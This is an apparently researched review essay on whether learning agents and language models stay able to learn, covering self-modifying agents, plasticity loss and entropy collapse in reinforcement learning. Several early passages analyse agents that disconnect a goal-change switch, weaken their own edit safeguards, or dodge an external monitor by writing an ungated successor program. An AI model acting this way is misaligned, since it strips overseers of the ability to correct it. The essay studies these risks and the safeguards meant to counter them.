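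A change of goal has the opposite effect. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of cups of tea it makes, about 100 a day, and there is a 50% chance that its owner will use a switch to change its goal to coffee tomorrow. Leaving the switch connected lowers the robot's expected utility, under its current utility function, by 50 cups a day, so it will disconnect the switch if it can. The same robot would use a thermometer that shows when the water has boiled, because that helps it make tea. A test of how well it learns about kettles would therefore not show whether it accepts a new goal.

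Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If they make the utility function change as the agent learns, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove any random exploration or Thompson sampling they added, because these usually lower its expected utility. The difficulty is smaller if the agent has a fixed goal of doing what its owner wants, since an instruction to make coffee is then useful information about what the owner wants.

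The model builds on Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2011 work on agents that can rewrite their own code. They noted that such agents become mortal in a sense, since they can change themselves so that they no longer pursue their utility functions. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, their companion paper, adds a "delusion box" with which an agent can alter its own inputs. A reward-seeking agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, a two-thirds probability that the box exists is enough.

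In a simplified case where the environment can also edit the agent's code, Ring and Orseau argue that the best reward-seeking agent acts like one whose only goal is to preserve its original code. They also show that such a survival agent can stop exploring for good. If an action once briefly deleted its program, the agent may never try that action again, and so never find out that the danger has passed. An agent that seeks knowledge avoids the delusion box because it learns nothing from inputs it writes itself.

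### Too many hypotheses for the data

An agent that wants to keep learning can still damage its ability to learn by making edits that look like improvements. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, divide the parts it might edit into five "axes":

- algorithmic: the update rule and its settings, such as the step size
- representational: the hypotheses the agent can express
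- architectural: how information flows through the agent, including its layers, tools and memory
- substrate: the machine it runs on
- metacognitive: the procedure that selects and approves edits

In their model, the agent makes an edit only if it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that an agent with too much power to reason about its successors can become inconsistent and approve obviously bad edits, while one with too little may reject obviously good ones. The main theorem depends only on which hypotheses the edits can reach, so it applies however the agent decides which edits to approve.

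Wang and colleagues ask whether the agent's hypotheses remain PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable. A family of hypotheses is PAC learnable if some learner, given enough random examples, will very probably choose a hypothesis almost as accurate as the best one in the family. The number of examples needed can depend on the desired accuracy and confidence but not on the source of the data, so the guarantee is called distribution-free.

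Whether such a number exists depends on the family's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way with yes and no. Consider rules that label a number "yes" if it is at least k. These have VC dimension 1, because none of them can label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger one "no". For a family with VC dimension K, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best accuracy with probability 1 − δ is roughly

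(K + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

This leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. For an ε of 0.05 and 95% confidence, it gives about 5,200 examples if K is 10 and about 41,000 if K is 100.

In Wang and colleagues' main example, an agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It can raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its utility. Polynomials of degree up to d have VC dimension d + 1, so without a cap on the degree, the VC dimension can grow without limit.

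Suppose the agent has 100 examples, drawn from 200 points labelled by coin tosses. Some polynomial of degree 199 or less labels all 200 points correctly. But the agent has seen at most 100 of the labels and can only guess the rest, so on average it will get at least a quarter of the points wrong. The same construction works for any number of examples, since a polynomial of high enough degree can always label all the points correctly.

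Wang and colleagues define the policy-reachable family as all the hypotheses the agent could come to consider through the edits it would approve. They prove that this family is distribution-free PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The limit has to apply to the whole family because small sets of hypotheses can add up to a very large one. For example, if an agent considers one hypothesis at a time but can replace it with any other, its current set always has a VC dimension of zero, but the family it can reach may have an infinite VC dimension. Switching to a different training algorithm doesn't enlarge the family, though switching to a new architecture may.

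### Losing the guarantee and losing the ability to learn

Unlike an agent with a zero prior, which has ruled out the truth, the agent with unlimited polynomials may have the truth among its hypotheses, along with too many others that fit the same data. More data would often solve this problem, and so would a different way of choosing among the hypotheses.

An agent that loses a distribution-free guarantee may still be able to learn the task it actually faces. Suppose the true boundary comes from a cubic polynomial and the labels contain no errors. An agent that always picks the lowest degree that fits its data will never go above degree 3, so it needs no more examples than an agent restricted to cubics. A true polynomial of degree 50 would take more examples, but still finitely many. Without the guarantee, however, no single number of examples is enough for every possible true boundary. Wang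 and colleagues note that large neural networks often generalise much better than worst-case bounds predict, and they present a cap on capacity as a condition for guarantees, without claiming that large models fail.

Wang and colleagues' proof that a rational agent will destroy its own guarantee also needs a strong assumption, that the agent's utility function rewards VC dimension itself, so every increase counts as an improvement. Without that reward, an agent that cares only about fitting a fixed set of 100 examples would have no reason to go above polynomial degree 99, which is always enough for a perfect fit. It could still overfit badly by then, and Wang and colleagues correctly point out that any agent free to expand its hypotheses may lose the guarantee. But they don't show that agents with ordinary goals would expand them forever.

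One of their results does describe a loss caused by shrinking. An agent that moves to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can lose the ability to learn even the "at least k" rules for whole numbers. Suppose the new machine has only ten possible memory states, and after training each state labels numbers in a fixed way. Each number then has a pattern of ten yes-or-no labels, one from each state. Only 1,024 patterns are possible, so among any 1,025 whole numbers, at least two share a pattern. If the true k is the larger of these two, and only these two numbers appear, equally often, every state gives the wrong label half the time. The agent needs more memory to recover, however much data it gets.

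### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent should accept an edit only if it passes two tests. First, the edit must reduce error on validation data, which the agent did not train on, by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is a bound on how far validation error can be from true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The second test is a capacity cap, which requires all the agent's hypotheses to stay within a reference family that is fixed before anyone sees the validation data. The family's VC dimension can be at most K, which can depend on the amount of training data.

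For example, if ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, an edit has to reduce the validation error by 0.05, say from 0.20 to 0.15. The old true error was then at least 0.18 and the new one is at most 0.17, so the edit lowers the true error by at least 0.01. The bound on ε holds for the whole reference family at once, so the agent can use the same validation data for many edits. If the starting true error is 0.20 and the best achievable error in the family is 0.10, the rule allows at most ten edits.

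The rule is conservative and needs a lot of data. With K at 10 and 95% confidence, an ε of 0.02 requires about 32,000 validation examples, again ignoring constants. Even then, the agent will reject a real improvement of two percentage points unless the improvement measured on the validation data happens to be much larger. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.

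The cap brings back the risk of excluding the truth. If the reference family contains only polynomials of degree up to 9 and the true polynomial has degree 12, the agent is misspecified and can only learn the best approximation available. A designer can reduce this risk by raising the cap as data accumulate.

### Teachability

In a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same three researchers (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) apply these ideas to AI safety. They argue that tests of a self-modifying agent's current behaviour don't show whether people will still be able to correct it later. They call an agent teachable if, after any sequence of self-edits that its safeguards allow, it can still take in new human information, including corrections, new constraints and changed goals.

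Wang and colleagues describe three ways an agent could lose teachability. It might remove concepts, such as consent or deception, that don't help it earn reward, and then treat corrections about them as noise. It might give human feedback less weight in its update rule. Or its procedure for approving edits might start to reject edits that would make the agent easier to correct.

The earlier theorem gives little support to the first of these. An agent that deleted all its hypotheses but one would have a VC dimension of zero, so it would satisfy the theorem's condition but could no longer learn anything. The theorem is more relevant to another worry in the position paper, that a model with very high capacity could memorise a small set of corrections as special cases without changing its general behaviour.

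Reducing the weight on feedback can slow an agent's learning or stop it permanently. If each of ten edits halves the weight, a correction will move the agent about a thousandth as much as before, but enough corrections could still change it. At a weight of exactly zero, feedback will have no effect unless someone restores the weight. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents may have an incentive to make such edits. That is plausible for feedback that would change an agent's goals, as with the tea-making robot, but Good's theorem suggests that agents have an incentive to keep learning from feedback that helps them achieve their goals.

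Their experiment is a small test on synthetic data. They trained one classifier up to a limit on the total size of its update steps and let another continue to 2.4 times that limit. Both ended with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, 91.7% and 91.5%. The researchers then gave each the same limited corrective training and measured how much its accuracy improved on corrections it had not seen:

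| Classifier | Total step size | Gain from correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the limit | 2.40 | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 |
| Just past the limit | 2.56 | 0.0047 ± 0.0038 |
| Trained to the end | 5.76 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

The gain fell by 0.0006, or 12%, between the first classifier and the last, but the spread of each figure is about six times this difference. Even the classifier that stopped at the limit improved by only half a percentage point. Neither classifier edited itself, and both could still learn from corrections. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration of the mechanism, and it is at most weak evidence. They also cite work on plasticity loss in ordinary neural networks, which can become worse at learning after long training.

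Their practical proposals don't depend on this experiment. In a corrective-batch test, auditors would give the agent a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour or internal representations change. Auditors could also check whether the agent can unlearn a chosen behaviour within a fixed budget of examples and computing power. A learnability floor would require the agent to reject any edit that pushed its response to correction below a set level. A protected reserve would set aside some trainable capacity, such as a small add-on module, for corrective training only.

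A corrective-batch test is most useful if it includes related cases that the corrections did not cover, as the experiment did. Otherwise an agent could pass by memorising the corrections. The size of the change alone is also a poor measure, because an agent that accepts false corrections would score well.

All of these safeguards fail if the agent can edit them. An agent that expects to gain from an edit that the Two-Gate rule forbids also expects to gain from weakening the rule. Wang and colleagues' original guarantee applies only if the gate stays fixed or every change to it preserves the same cap. In the position paper, they suggest putting the gate outside the agent, for example in hardware, in a monitor that the agent cannot alter, or in an approval process run by people, though they accept that each option has limits. An external gate also checks only the edits that the agent submits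 to it, so the agent could avoid the check without editing itself, by writing a separate program that has no gate, like the successor that Ebtekar and Cohen warn about.

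## Neural networks that learn less and less

A neural network can lose plasticity even though its learning rule, gradient descent, stays the same. After long training, its weights become a bad starting point for learning anything new.

Loss of plasticity is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets worse at old ones. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from houses and then trains on stop signs and school buses. Forgetting would leave it unable to recognise cats, while loss of plasticity would make it learn to recognise stop signs less well than a new network would.

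### Thousands of tasks in a row

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues established the effect with long series of tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a thousand kinds, which gives about half a million possible pairs. For each pair, they trained the network with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

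The network got up to 88% of the test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, and at some step sizes it did worse. A linear network only takes weighted sums of the pixels and learns no intermediate features, so a deep network that only matches it is getting almost no benefit from its extra layers. The linear network's score could not decline because the researchers cleared the output weights before every task, so it started fresh each time. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports that the deep network's accuracy dropped from 89% to 77%.

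In a second test, an 18-layer network learned to classify small images, with five new classes added at a time until there were 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. Up to 40 classes, it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, but by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every two million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor. The robot did well until the first change, then did worse after each one. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments at three million steps, so they would miss the collapse. According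 to Dohare and colleagues, the robot forgot a good way of walking, and loss of plasticity kept it from learning one again.

### What changes inside the network

A new network has small random weights, and long training changes them in several ways that could make further learning harder.

Some units stop responding to their inputs. A common type of unit, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 and a bias of −2, and its input always lies between 0 and 1. The sum never rises above −1, so the output is always zero. Small changes to the weight or bias don't affect the output, so their gradients are zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. Dohare and colleagues found that up to 25% of the units stopped responding in this way over a series of 800 tasks with scrambled images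 of handwritten digits.

The weights also tend to grow. Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, limits how far each weight can move in one step. If the limit is 0.001, a weight of 0.1 can reach zero in about 100 steps, while a weight of 10 needs about 10,000.

The network's internal representation may lose rank, meaning its units provide less independent information. If 100 units always rise and fall together, the next layer gets no more information from them than from one. Effective rank measures the number of independent patterns in the units' activity, taking into account how strong each one is. Two equally strong patterns have an effective rank of 2, but if one accounts for 90% of the total strength and the other for 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4.

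Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, propose a fourth change, a loss of curvature. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 100 along one and 0.01 along the other. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent corrects an error in the first weight in one step but needs about 6,900 steps to halve an error in the second. A much larger step size would make the first weight overshoot further each time. Lewandowski and colleagues estimate the number of directions with appreciable curvature at the start of a new task, and find that it falls as networks lose plasticity.

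### Evidence that separates the mechanisms

Dead units cannot fully explain the loss of plasticity. A leaky ReLU outputs a small negative number where an ordinary ReLU outputs zero, so it always passes on some gradient. Yet in an experiment on a small set of digits with shuffled labels, Lewandowski and colleagues found that networks of leaky ReLUs still lost plasticity, even though their weight updates were growing. Low rank doesn't explain every case either. In the same experiment, networks with another type of unit lost rank but kept learning well, and leaky ReLU networks lost plasticity even when the researchers added a penalty that kept the rank high.

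*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) found that weight size, the rank of the representation and the number of inactive units each correlated with better learning in some problems and worse learning in others.

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) conclude that several mechanisms can each cause plasticity loss independently. One is the size of the numbers the network has to predict. In reinforcement learning, an agent that discounts rewards by 1% for each step of delay may have to predict totals near 100. They showed that training on targets with a large average made networks worse at learning new targets later, even when the task stayed the same throughout the initial training.

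Curvature has the most consistent record so far. Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) that curvature collapses before a network fails on a new task, and that remedies designed for different causes all prevent the collapse. This suggests that different kinds of damage have a common result, which then slows learning. This finding doesn't explain what starts the damage, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what makes networks lose curvature.

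### Remedies

L2 regularisation, also known as weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero during training. With it, Dohare and colleagues' network kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On the scrambled digits, it reduced the loss of learning ability but didn't prevent it. The walking robot needed such strong regularisation that it got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. Shrink and Perturb combines L2 regularisation with small random changes to all the weights. It almost eliminated the loss of learning ability on the digits, but only within a narrow range of settings.

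Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, resets only the least useful units. It scores each unit by multiplying the average size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. It periodically gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. It doesn't reset that unit again until the unit has had time to learn. In the test with 100 classes, the best setting reset about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates, which eliminated the loss of learning ability. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, the network reached its best accuracy in about 10 passes through the data, while a new network needed about 125.

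Because new networks learn well, regularisation can also be used to keep the weights close to their initial state. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) penalises each weight for moving away from its initial value. Lewandowski and colleagues penalise only changes in the overall distribution of weights in a layer, so their method, unlike the first, lets two weights that start at 0.1 and −0.1 swap values without penalty. It did about as well as the first on digits and better on two harder image problems.

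In most of Lyle and colleagues' tests, networks that combined weight decay with layer normalisation improved over 20 successive tasks. Layer normalisation rescales the inputs to a layer's units so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind of normalisation worsened the loss of learning ability in the long run, so the benefit may depend on the type of normalisation or on combining it with weight decay.

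Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component as well as gradient descent. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because L2 regularisation, which adds no randomness, was enough to sustain learning on ImageNet.

### Whether the loss is permanent

Parts of a network can get stuck permanently under ordinary gradient descent. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) proves this for frozen units and cloned units. Two cloned units in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, so they receive identical gradients and stay identical forever, which leaves the network with one fewer useful unit. Adding noise to the weights separates them. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can also separate them because the two units then receive different updates.

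A dead unit may also recover by itself. If earlier layers change so that the input to the unit in the example above ranges from 0 to 3, the sum becomes positive for inputs above 2, and the unit can learn again. Lyle and colleagues saw many units die just after a change of task and some recover later. They point out that loss of plasticity, as they define it, can be temporary. Units in the first layer can't be revived by changes in earlier layers because their inputs are the data themselves. In the digit experiment, a first-layer unit that died never recovered.

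The evidence on whole networks shows that learning slows or becomes limited more often than it stops completely. After 2,000 tasks, the ImageNet network could still learn to tell two new kinds of object apart with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The robot that failed in every episode came closer to a complete stop, but the experiment ran for a finite number of steps, so it can't show that the robot would never learn.

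Engineers can restore a network's ability to learn by resetting the whole network, but this erases what it knew. Resetting only dead units erases no knowledge, since they contribute nothing to the output. Continual backpropagation also resets weak units that still work. It measures their usefulness only on current data, so it may erase a unit that was important for an earlier task. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve forgetting.

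### Where the effect is weak or has another cause

Many experiments on plasticity change the task abruptly. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels and replaced either all the labels at once or a small fraction at a time, keeping the total number of replacements the same. Replacing 1% at a time did little harm. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also finds less plasticity loss when the environment changes gradually, and suggests blending successive tasks as a remedy. Dohare and colleagues still found some loss on a slowly changing problem with all six types of unit they tried, though their networks had only five hidden units.

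A network trained on a short series of tasks may not lose any of its ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues expect little benefit from their method when a developer pretrains a network once and then fine-tunes it a few times.

In reinforcement learning, poor performance can have causes other than plasticity loss. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that noise in the environment speeds up plasticity loss, but that in the hardest settings the main cause of failure was instability in the agent's estimates of future reward, which it trains partly on its own later estimates. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PPO, how randomly the agent acts significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Exploration can therefore affect both the evidence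 an agent collects and its ability to learn from that evidence.

### Overtrained language models

Developers pretrain language models on huge amounts of text and then fine-tune them. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can make the final model worse. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters (adjustable weights), saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. They saw no such effect in models with seven billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

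Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, those with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduced the damage but could also limit what the model learned.

Much of this is forgetting, since the general benchmarks measure skills the model had before fine-tuning. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining didn't hurt performance on the image task, though some other skills declined more. The lower score on instruction following is closer to a loss of plasticity, because that was what the model was supposed to learn.

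In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) describe overtrained models as more plastic, since fine-tuning changes them more easily. They attribute this to the common practice of shrinking the step size towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply. In SmolLM3-3B, a model whose step size stayed constant for most of pretraining, both sharpness and later forgetting rose suddenly when the step size began to fall. This is probably not the whole explanation, because in Springer and colleagues' small models the step size always fell to zero by the end of pretraining, and fragility still increased with the amount of data.

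Pretraining settings can also make a model easier to adapt. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models pretrained with more weight decay gained more from fine-tuning. A developer who chooses settings only by how well the base model predicts text may therefore miss the ones that would produce the best model after fine-tuning.

### Larger models and longer training

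Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested plasticity more directly in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). They trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each per round. The models had 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent individual tokens. After every round they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy. Vietnamese was new to the model each time, so forgetting it could not affect the result.

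At first, experience with other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Later they all began to learn it more slowly. The decline started after the first round in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when it begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by about 77%. The formula predicts that the decline will start at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. Springer and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, so a model like that might already be past this point. But that prediction extends the formula to models more than 20 times larger than any in the experiment.

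The measured effects were small, mostly changes of a few per cent or less in larger models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also compared each model with itself after the first round, whereas the usual test for loss of plasticity compares it with a new network. A decline on their measure therefore doesn't show that the model learns Vietnamese worse than a new network would.

Three of the smaller models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes of task. Again, no single mechanism explained all the results. The average weight in a model with 106 million parameters shrank for 12 rounds while its learning got worse, and a model with 12 million parameters declined severely without any increase in nearly inactive units after the fifth round.

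### Too much fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on example answers before training it with rewards. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuned for 2 passes through a set of mathematics examples and the other for 32. They gave both the same reinforcement learning, then tested them on eight benchmarks. They also tried repairing the overtrained model before reinforcement learning by averaging its weights with the base model's and resetting the units that contributed most to its overconfidence.

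| Model | Average score before reinforcement learning | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The repair restored the model's ability to improve but at first cut its score by almost half. Its later gain of 12.1 points is therefore partly a result of starting lower. On final scores, which are a fairer comparison, the repaired model did 2.6 points better than the unrepaired one and slightly better than the model with only 2 passes. In a similar test of tool use with an 8-billion-parameter model, the repair raised the final average only from 52.5 to 53.9. The method also requires a copy of the base model.

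Thirty-two passes is a deliberately extreme amount of fine-tuning. It left the model so confident that the average entropy of its next-token predictions fell from 0.184 to 0.024. During reinforcement learning, the overtrained model had larger gradients than the other model, yet its weights moved less. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, but part of the problem may be that such a confident model rarely tries a different answer, so it gets few rewards for better ones. They didn't test whether the overtrained model could still learn quickly from new labelled examples. That test would help separate the two explanations.

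## Language models after reinforcement learning: which answers stay learnable

A language model can keep its plasticity and still fail to learn a correct answer from rewards, because it almost never produces that answer. This problem matters most in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the model's answers, usually to mathematics or programming problems, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The model sees no worked solutions, so it can learn only from the answers it writes.

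### The parallel with Bayes' rule

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

expected reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) gives the best policy for this goal as

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

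where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In odds form, the starting odds of one answer against another are multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). This is Bayes' rule with the starting model as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood ratio.

If β is 0.1, a correct answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, the factor is about 22,000. A correct answer that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 rises to 69%, and one that starts at one in a million rises to about 2%. An answer that starts at exactly zero stays there, like a hypothesis with a zero prior, because giving it any probability would make the penalty infinite.

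In practice, a softmax gives every answer a probability above zero unless engineers cut off unlikely tokens. The formula also describes only the best policy, which training may never reach. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash?* that under the ideal policy for right-or-wrong rewards, the probability of every correct answer to a question rises by the same factor, so no question gets harder to solve. Real models do lose correct answers during training, so the cause must be how training departs from this ideal.

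### The push on a rare answer

Suppose a model chooses between two answers whose rewards differ by 1, and the better one has probability p. The reward gradient for the better answer's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.000001 when p is one in a million. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, raising p from one in a million to one half takes about 500,000 steps, while raising it from one in a hundred takes fewer than 60. Training on labelled examples raises p from one in a million to one half in only eight steps, because its gradient is largest when p is small.

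Real training estimates the gradient from samples. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and compares them with one another. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, state its central formula:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

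Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26, so a single success has a large effect. But if the only correct answer has a probability of one in a million, it turns up in only about one in 60,000 such groups. In all the others, every answer gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The same happens when every answer in a group is correct.

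Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved the general theorem behind this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. If the rewards of a model's own answers to an input have a small standard deviation, the expected gradient for that input is also small, however poor the average reward is. Their upper limit on the gradient is proportional to the standard deviation to the power 2/3. In the two-answer example, the true gradient is the square of the standard deviation, so it shrinks faster than the theorem requires. Earlier researchers had shown this for the special case of a policy that is nearly certain of one action.

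The theorem also covers PPO. Adam doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and inputs with little spread in their rewards still contribute almost nothing to that gradient.

Razin and colleagues looked for such inputs in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many inputs where rewards were low and barely varied between the model's answers, and reinforcement learning did little to raise the rewards on these inputs. A short phase of supervised training beforehand fixed this, while larger steps, a flatter softmax and an entropy bonus were not enough. In some datasets, supervised training on labelled answers for 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

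*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same remedy to reasoning. Its method samples each problem many times to find those at the edge of the model's ability, then adds a little guidance from a teacher on a few of them. Some attempts then succeed, so the group has mixed rewards and training can reinforce the successes. With 256 attempts per problem, the method improved results more consistently than ordinary RLVR.

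### Entropy collapse

Training can also make an answer rare. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 80% of the time and by a second method 1% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer the other 19%. One exact gradient step with a step size of 1 raises the first method to 84% and cuts the wrong answer to 15%. It also lowers the second method to 0.91%, even though both methods earn the same reward. The step raises each method's score in proportion to its current probability, so the first method's score rises 80 times as much as the second's. The entropy of the three options falls from 0.54 to 0.47 nats.

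When this happens quickly across many tokens, researchers call it entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied it in eleven models from four families, without a penalty for leaving the starting model. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual improvement. Performance R and entropy H closely followed the curve

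R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b are fitted constants. If the curve holds, performance can't exceed b − a, the value it reaches when the entropy runs out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, saw the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model fall from about 0.25 to nearly zero under GRPO, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps.

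Cui and colleagues explain the fall by a covariance. For a small step of size η, the change in entropy at one position in the text is approximately

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log p, p × advantage)

where p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also tend to have the higher advantages. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort the updates into four kinds. Rewarding a common token or penalising a rare one lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare token or penalising a common one raises it.

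GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and most of those tokens are common ones, so rewarding correct responses mostly lowers entropy. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this decline reinforces itself, because the model samples fewer rare tokens as entropy falls, and training then has fewer chances to reward them.

Researchers disagree about how well the covariance formula predicts real training. In three models, Hao and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08 between its estimates and the measured changes, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula, which accounts for more factors. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports weak correlations, and suggests that the theory assumes plain gradient descent while engineers use other optimisers. But Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy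 Is Equal*, computed a covariance over the whole vocabulary and correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between saved checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, excluding failed runs. The mechanism therefore seems right, though the simple formula predicts the size of individual changes poorly.

### Methods that keep entropy up

The traditional remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward, but this works badly in language models. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a bonus with a weight of 0.005 reduced a model's output to nonsense by training step 40, although a weight of 0.001 did not. With a vocabulary of over a hundred thousand tokens, the easiest way to raise entropy is to spread probability over meaningless ones. Jiang and colleagues instead applied the bonus only to plausible tokens, at the positions where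 the model was least certain, and aimed for the starting level of entropy rather than the maximum. When the model's most frequent answer was taken as its final one, this method averaged 54.6 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for the best rival method.

Cui and colleagues restrained the small share of token updates with the largest covariance. According to the method's documentation, *Recipe*, in the open-source training library verl, this beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

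Several methods from 2026 change the weight of individual token updates:

- Luo and colleagues give extra weight to rare tokens in correct responses whenever average entropy drops below a target. A 7-billion-parameter model trained stably for more than 5,000 steps. On two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, average accuracy was 4% to 8% higher than with DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, and other rivals.
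- Xu and colleagues rescale the updates so that rises and falls in entropy roughly cancel. If the falls in a batch add up to 3 and the rises to 1, their method multiplies the first group by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, which makes both totals 1.5. It had the best overall results with two base models on six mathematics benchmarks.
- *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule that increases the advantage of rare correct tokens and reduces that of common ones.

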